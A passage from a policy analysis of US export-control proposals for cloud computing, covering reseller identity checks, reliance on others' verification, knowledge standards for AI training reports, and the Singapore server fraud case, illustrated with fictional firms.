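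The older program for China and India, which has run since 2007, provides more evidence about pre-approval. Few companies joined, and many of them were large manufacturers. In 2008 the Wisconsin Project, a group that studies weapons proliferation, argued that two of the first five approved companies in China had links to the country's military industry. Approval was very valuable to the companies that had it, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which used it to bring American equipment into their chip factories in China.

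In August 2025 BIS announced it was withdrawing both companies' approvals. It called the program a loophole and did not accuse either company of breaking its conditions. The companies had 120 days to obtain licenses, and reportedly received approvals for 2026 that they would have to renew each year. A company can therefore lose a pre-approval through a policy change alone. The 120 days' notice was still more than section 7.306 would guarantee Northline.

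It is unconfirmed whether a data center can apply for VEU status today. The November 2026 license rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports, and amended the part of the export regulations that contains the VEU program. An operator should check the current text of section 748.15 to find out whether it can apply. The answer matters most in the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security has just begun to require licenses for advanced chips. Those countries would fit the 2024 program's description of eligible destinations, so a data center there would have good reason to apply if the program still exists.

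## Relying on identity checks made by resellers and others

A provider without an exemption can still avoid some identity checks if another firm has already done them. This is useful in cloud computing because the company that owns the chips often isn't the one that deals with the customer. But when there are several firms between the chip owner and the user, each may assume another has checked the user's identity.

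### One check or two

Suppose a reseller in Lisbon has 500 customers on servers it rents from Northline Cloud. If each identity check takes 20 minutes, checking all of them takes the reseller about 167 hours. Repeating the checks would take Northline another 167 hours, and it would first have to get the customers' names. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that resellers guard their customer data closely and would suffer commercial harm if they had to share it with suppliers. This is plausible, since a supplier with the list could offer the same customers a lower price.

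The reseller is usually better placed to check identities because it sends the invoices and answers the support calls. The coalition asked BIS to assign duties according to which firm has the information, rather than impose the same duties on every firm in the chain.

Dropping the second firm's check can let more false identities through. If each firm independently caught 80 of every 100 false identities, one check would miss 20 and two together would miss four. The second check would help much less if both firms looked at the same forged passport.

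### Who counts as a reseller

Under the January 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to provide the service to someone else. The preamble specifies that the account is with a US provider, but the rule text doesn't, which matters when one reseller sells to another. Suppose the Lisbon reseller sells capacity to a smaller company in Nairobi, which resells it to the public. Under the preamble's definition, the Nairobi company is an ordinary customer, so the Lisbon reseller would verify the company and its owners, but nobody would have to verify the people using the servers. The rule text is broad enough to make the Nairobi company a foreign reseller too, but Northline would then have to supervise a firm it has no contract with.

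The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a narrower definition, covering only companies that resell with the provider's express authorization and pass on the same capabilities they bought. The second condition is sensible, because a company that rents servers to run an online photo editor isn't reselling them. The first would leave out companies that resell without telling the provider, and investigators would probably be most interested in those.

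Some companies also rent chips to train AI models for customers who never run software of their own. Identity checks would cover the company doing the training but not its customers. The proposal's separate reports on AI training are broader, because they cover transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person".

### American resellers that borrow a program

The proposal treats an American reseller as a provider, so Birchfield Hosting, the fictional eight-person firm, would have to run its own identity checks. To make this easier, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that a US reseller could, by agreement, "reference, use, rely on, or adopt" its supplier's Customer Identification Program (CIP). But Section 7.302(b), the text that would have become law, leaves out "rely on".

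The omission may be an accident, but it could determine how much work Birchfield saves. A CIP is a set of procedures for collecting and verifying customer information, and a reseller that adopts one still has to follow them for every foreign customer. Relying on the supplier could also mean, for example, sending new customers to the supplier's verification page and accepting the result. A revised rule should specify whether a reseller can rely on the supplier's procedures, its checks or both.

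The option is also available only if the supplier agrees, and the proposal doesn't oblige it to. The reseller must be "only a reseller", so a company that resells Northline's servers and also rents out ten of its own would need its own program. And the option covers only the requirements of section 7.302, so Birchfield would still have to certify its program to Commerce every year under section 7.304.

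Birchfield would also remain liable. The proposal prohibits a provider from failing to implement or maintain a CIP, and makes no exception for a provider that followed a supplier's defective procedures. Birchfield could ask for a contract that makes the supplier pay for its mistakes, but a small reseller has little power to negotiate one with a large cloud company, and the government would still fine Birchfield.

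Whether the supplier also has a duty toward Birchfield's customers is less clear. The rule text defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider for an account. The supplier's customer is therefore Birchfield, an American company whose account the rules mostly don't apply to. But under the preamble, an American account needs verification once any part of it is resold to a foreigner, so Birchfield's account would need it upon the first foreign sale. The supplier might then feel obliged to verify people whom Birchfield had already checked. BIS could have prevented this by stating that a provider has no duty toward customers whom a US reseller must verify.

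### Foreign resellers

BIS can't easily inspect or fine a company in Lisbon, so the proposal regulates such a company through the company's American supplier. Northline could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller maintained its own written CIP. Northline would keep a copy and give it to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request. It would also collect the information for the reseller's certification, submit it every year, and notify Commerce before supplying any new foreign reseller.

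The section on foreign resellers doesn't repeat the permission to adopt a supplier's program. The Lisbon company could presumably copy Northline's procedures if Northline consented, but it would need its own document, suited to its own customers.

The ten-day deadline applies only to the written program. Commerce would learn how the reseller checks its customers, but not who they are. The customer records would be in Portugal, under European privacy law, and investigators might have to go through the Portuguese authorities to get them. Northline's contract could give it the right to see the records, though the proposal doesn't require this.

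The preamble and the rule text differ again on when a provider must drop a reseller. According to the preamble, the provider must end the relationship within 30 calendar days of receiving evidence that the reseller has no working CIP or is linked to malicious activity. Under section 7.303(e), a provider that receives such evidence must first "take steps to close the foreign reseller account". The 30-day limit applies if the provider knows that the reseller hasn't fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would otherwise increase the risk of misuse.

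The text doesn't specify when the 30 days start. Suppose Northline learns on March 1 that the reseller has been skipping checks. The reseller promises to improve, and on March 25 Northline finds that nothing has changed. The deadline could be March 31 or April 24. Either way, all 500 customers could lose their servers, including those the reseller had checked properly. A fairer rule would let Northline take over the customers it could verify.

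The procedure for AI training reports is more lenient. If a foreign reseller fails to report a customer's large training run, the provider asks for an explanation and proof of a remedy, suspends service if it doesn't get them, and can resume after adequate assurances. But a reseller can meet its deadline and still cause the provider to miss its own. The reseller has 15 days after learning of a run to tell the provider, while the provider has to file within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller that learns of the run on day 25 could report on time on day 40, ten days after the provider's filing was due.

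Northline is liable mainly for keeping a bad reseller, because the proposal prohibits a provider from doing further business with a foreign reseller that has no working CIP. A single forged passport that deceived a careful reseller wouldn't normally show that the reseller's program had failed. A reseller that lied about its program might also be liable, because the ban on false statements to Commerce includes those made "indirectly through any other person". However, the fine could be hard to collect abroad.

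### How banks rely on each other

American banks have a more developed reliance rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank may let another financial institution carry out any part of its identification procedures for a customer they share. A bank opening an account for a stockbroker's client, for example, could use the broker's checks. The bank has to meet three conditions:

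- its reliance is reasonable under the circumstances;
- the other institution must have an anti-money-laundering program under US law, and a federal financial regulator supervises it;
- the other institution signs a contract to certify each year that it has implemented that program and will perform the agreed checks.

The regulation doesn't specify who is liable if the other institution makes a mistake. When the Treasury Department and the bank regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they said they would not hold the bank responsible if its reliance was reasonable and it had the required contract and certifications. A bank can also hire an ordinary contractor to check identities without meeting these conditions, but it remains responsible for the contractor's work.

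| Arrangement | Who checks the customer | Who is liable for a careless check |
|---|---|---|
| US reseller adopts its supplier's CIP | The reseller, following the supplier's procedures | The reseller |
| Foreign reseller under the January 2024 proposal | The reseller, under its own CIP | The US provider, if it keeps dealing with a reseller whose program fails |
| Bank relies on a regulated institution | The other institution | Not the relying bank, if it met the conditions |
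| Bank hires a contractor | The contractor | The bank |

The Lisbon reseller could sign the contract and send the yearly certificate. It might well be reasonable for Northline to rely on the reseller if it had a good record and let Northline see its files. But the reseller couldn't meet the condition on federal supervision. An American cloud company couldn't meet it either, because no US financial regulator supervises how it identifies customers. National authorities supervise many European cloud companies for cybersecurity, but this supervision mainly covers how well the companies protect their systems, not whether they know who their customers are.

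This condition gives the bank's certificate most of its value. Government examiners inspect the other institution's program and can punish it for a false certificate. Without such examiners, the Lisbon reseller would be vouching for itself. The bank rule also assumes that both institutions have a relationship with the customer, so the bank has some chance to notice a problem. Northline may never have any contact with the reseller's customers.

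A drafter could replace federal supervision with outside audits or an agreement between governments, or require the provider to recheck a sample of the reseller's files. Rechecking 50 of the 500 files would cost Northline about $1,950 at BIS's rates. If the reseller had been careless and a tenth of the files were bad, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 1 percent. But if only one customer was a front company, there would be a 90 percent chance that the sample didn't include its file, and a well-prepared file might pass the recheck anyway.

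### Certificates from customers

To report on AI training, a provider would have to know what its customer is computing, which even a careful identity check doesn't reveal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition requested a safe harbor for these reports that would let a provider rely on a customer's certificate that its model didn't meet Commerce's technical conditions.

This request has no exception for a provider that knew or should have known the certificate was false, although the television-caption rule that the coalition cited as a precedent has one. A provider could therefore accept a certificate that its own records contradicted.

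Those records would often make a certificate unnecessary. If Commerce set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a customer would need at least 14 million hours on H100 chips to reach it, even if every chip ran at its full 8-bit speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost $28 million. Northline could therefore rule out a reportable run for any customer with a smaller H100 contract, as long as the customer wasn't also using chips elsewhere. Only a few large customers would have to certify anything, so Northline could ask them detailed questions.

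Certificates can also go out of date. In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the planned model falls outside the reporting rule. After training starts, changes to the procedure or new insights about the model give the American company reason to believe the model will meet the reporting conditions. The transaction then becomes reportable. A certificate signed at the start should therefore oblige the customer to report changes, and should state the planned number of operations, the chips and the dates. Northline could not check a bare statement that the model is "not covered" against its own data.

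### What it means to know

Both the AI training reports and the November 2026 license rule depend on "knowledge". The January 2024 proposal uses the export-law definition, under which being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's "conscious disregard" of facts it has or its willful avoidance of facts it could have learned.

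If a Northline salesperson heard that a customer was buying chips for a Chinese parent company, and a manager told the staff not to ask about it, Northline would have trouble claiming ignorance. But if nobody at Northline had reason to be suspicious, failing to investigate further wouldn't ordinarily be willful avoidance. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, holding that willful blindness requires both believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acting to avoid learning it.

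BIS blurred this line in its own proposal, where the discussion of penalties refers to a provider that "knows or should know" of a reportable transaction. That wording could cover a provider that was merely careless, such as one that failed to read a customer's public announcement of a new model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition read the standard as including such constructive knowledge and complained that it assumed more insight into customers' work than is practical. This objection would be weaker if BIS had used only the export-law definition, which doesn't require a provider to monitor every program its customers run.

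Certificates help under either standard, because they show that the provider asked. They don't cancel out contrary evidence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule's license requirement covers data centers that provide significant compute "to or for" companies of concern. The word "for" suggests that a data center can't avoid the rule by selling to a Singapore reseller that it knows is buying for a Chinese company. If the data center doesn't know who the reseller's customers are, the result depends on why it doesn't know. A contract that forbids the reseller to name its customers would look bad, while one that requires it to disclose any customer with a parent in a country of concern would be much easier to defend.

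### A provider, a reseller and a false customer

Suppose an animation studio registered in Cyprus asks the Lisbon reseller for 1,000 H100s in Northline's Malaysian data center. The studio names a Cypriot businesswoman as its owner and certifies that it will use the chips to render films. In fact, a company in Shenzhen owns the studio and plans to train a language model. The order exceeds the November 2026 rule's threshold, so Northline would need a license if it knew the truth.

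Under the January 2024 proposal, the reseller collects the studio's identity, ownership, payment and login details. Northline has the same information about the reseller, but not about the studio. Northline can see how many chips the account holds, how much power they use and how much data passes between them, but only the studio knows who will use the finished model.

| False statement | Who receives it | What could contradict it | Who has that evidence |
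|---|---|---|---|
| The studio is a real business | The reseller | Company register, past films, a call to its office | The reseller, if it looks |
| The businesswoman owns it | The reseller | Payments or logins from Shenzhen | The reseller |
| The chips will render films | The reseller | Constant heavy traffic between chips for weeks | Northline |
| The reseller checks its customers | Northline | Missing or careless files | The reseller, until Northline asks for a sample |

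The reseller could detect the false ownership claim if the studio is careless. A Shenzhen company that pays through a Cypriot bank and connects through a server in Europe would give the reseller fewer clues, and the reseller's file would then be complete but contain a false name.

The claim about films is easier to disprove, because rendering can usually be divided into separate frames, while training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. But neither firm has all the evidence. Northline can see the traffic between the chips but has never read the certificate. The reseller has the certificate but may see only a monthly bill for 1,000 chips, which is what the studio ordered.

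The two firms could solve this without sharing the customer list. The reseller could give each customer a code number and tell Northline only the number, the stated purpose and whether the customer has a parent company in a country of concern. Northline could compare the stated purpose with what the machines were doing and ask the reseller about any mismatch. The reseller would keep the names to itself unless investigators needed them. This would cost very little for a few large customers, and the firms could skip it for the many who rent a single server.

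It would work only if the reseller was honest. A reseller helping the studio could choose a purpose that fit the traffic, such as training a model for a European company. Northline would then need to see the file itself.

### Screening remote users in China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made chip buyers responsible for part of this work. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews license applications for certain exports to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse these applications, but now decides them case by case if the applicant meets several conditions. One condition is that the chips' final recipient, the "ultimate consignee", screens remote users.

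The recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, blacklisted companies, and anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The exporter obtains a description of the procedures and submits it to BIS. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will give prohibited users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. The recipient and its customers also can't transfer a trained model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

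An exporter in California therefore has to vouch for facts known mainly to a data center in China. The rule lets the exporter get the information from the recipient, but doesn't specify what the recipient must ask customers, how it must verify their answers or how long it must keep records. As under the bank rule, there is a certificate, but no American regulator supervises the data center that checks the customers. BIS reserves the right to confirm the exporter's statements by any method it sees fit, though confirming the identity of a remote user in China would be hard.

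The same rule is much stricter about the chips. Before export, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the deal has to test a sample from each shipment. BIS didn't require a similar outside check on the KYC procedures, although a chip's speed is much easier to verify than a customer's identity.

The rule also does little to spare small customers, because the exporter must list remote users with ties to China or seven other places, however little computing they use. Most customers of a Chinese cloud company are in China, so the list could include nearly all of them, even a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. A volume threshold for the list would remove most of these names, and the ban on prohibited users could still apply to everyone.

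### The Singapore server case

A prosecution in Singapore shows how a false statement about the end user might pass through a supply chain. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The case concerns server sales, not cloud rental, but the suppliers also depended on the buyer's word.

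Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following month that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth about $390 million.

Prosecutors accused two of the men of conspiring in 2024 to falsely assure a supplier that the servers would go only to the authorized users. They accused the third of falsely claiming in 2023 that a Singapore company was the end user. Press reports linked the case to DeepSeek, but Shanmugam said that the authorities did not yet know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The charges don't establish who used the machines, and the outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

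According to Shanmugam, the investigation began with an anonymous tip. A reseller's employee may be the only person besides the customer who knows that the customer's paperwork is false, so rules that let firms rely on each other's checks should also make it safe to report faulty ones. The January 2024 proposal gave an address for reporting violations but offered informants neither a reward nor protection from retaliation.
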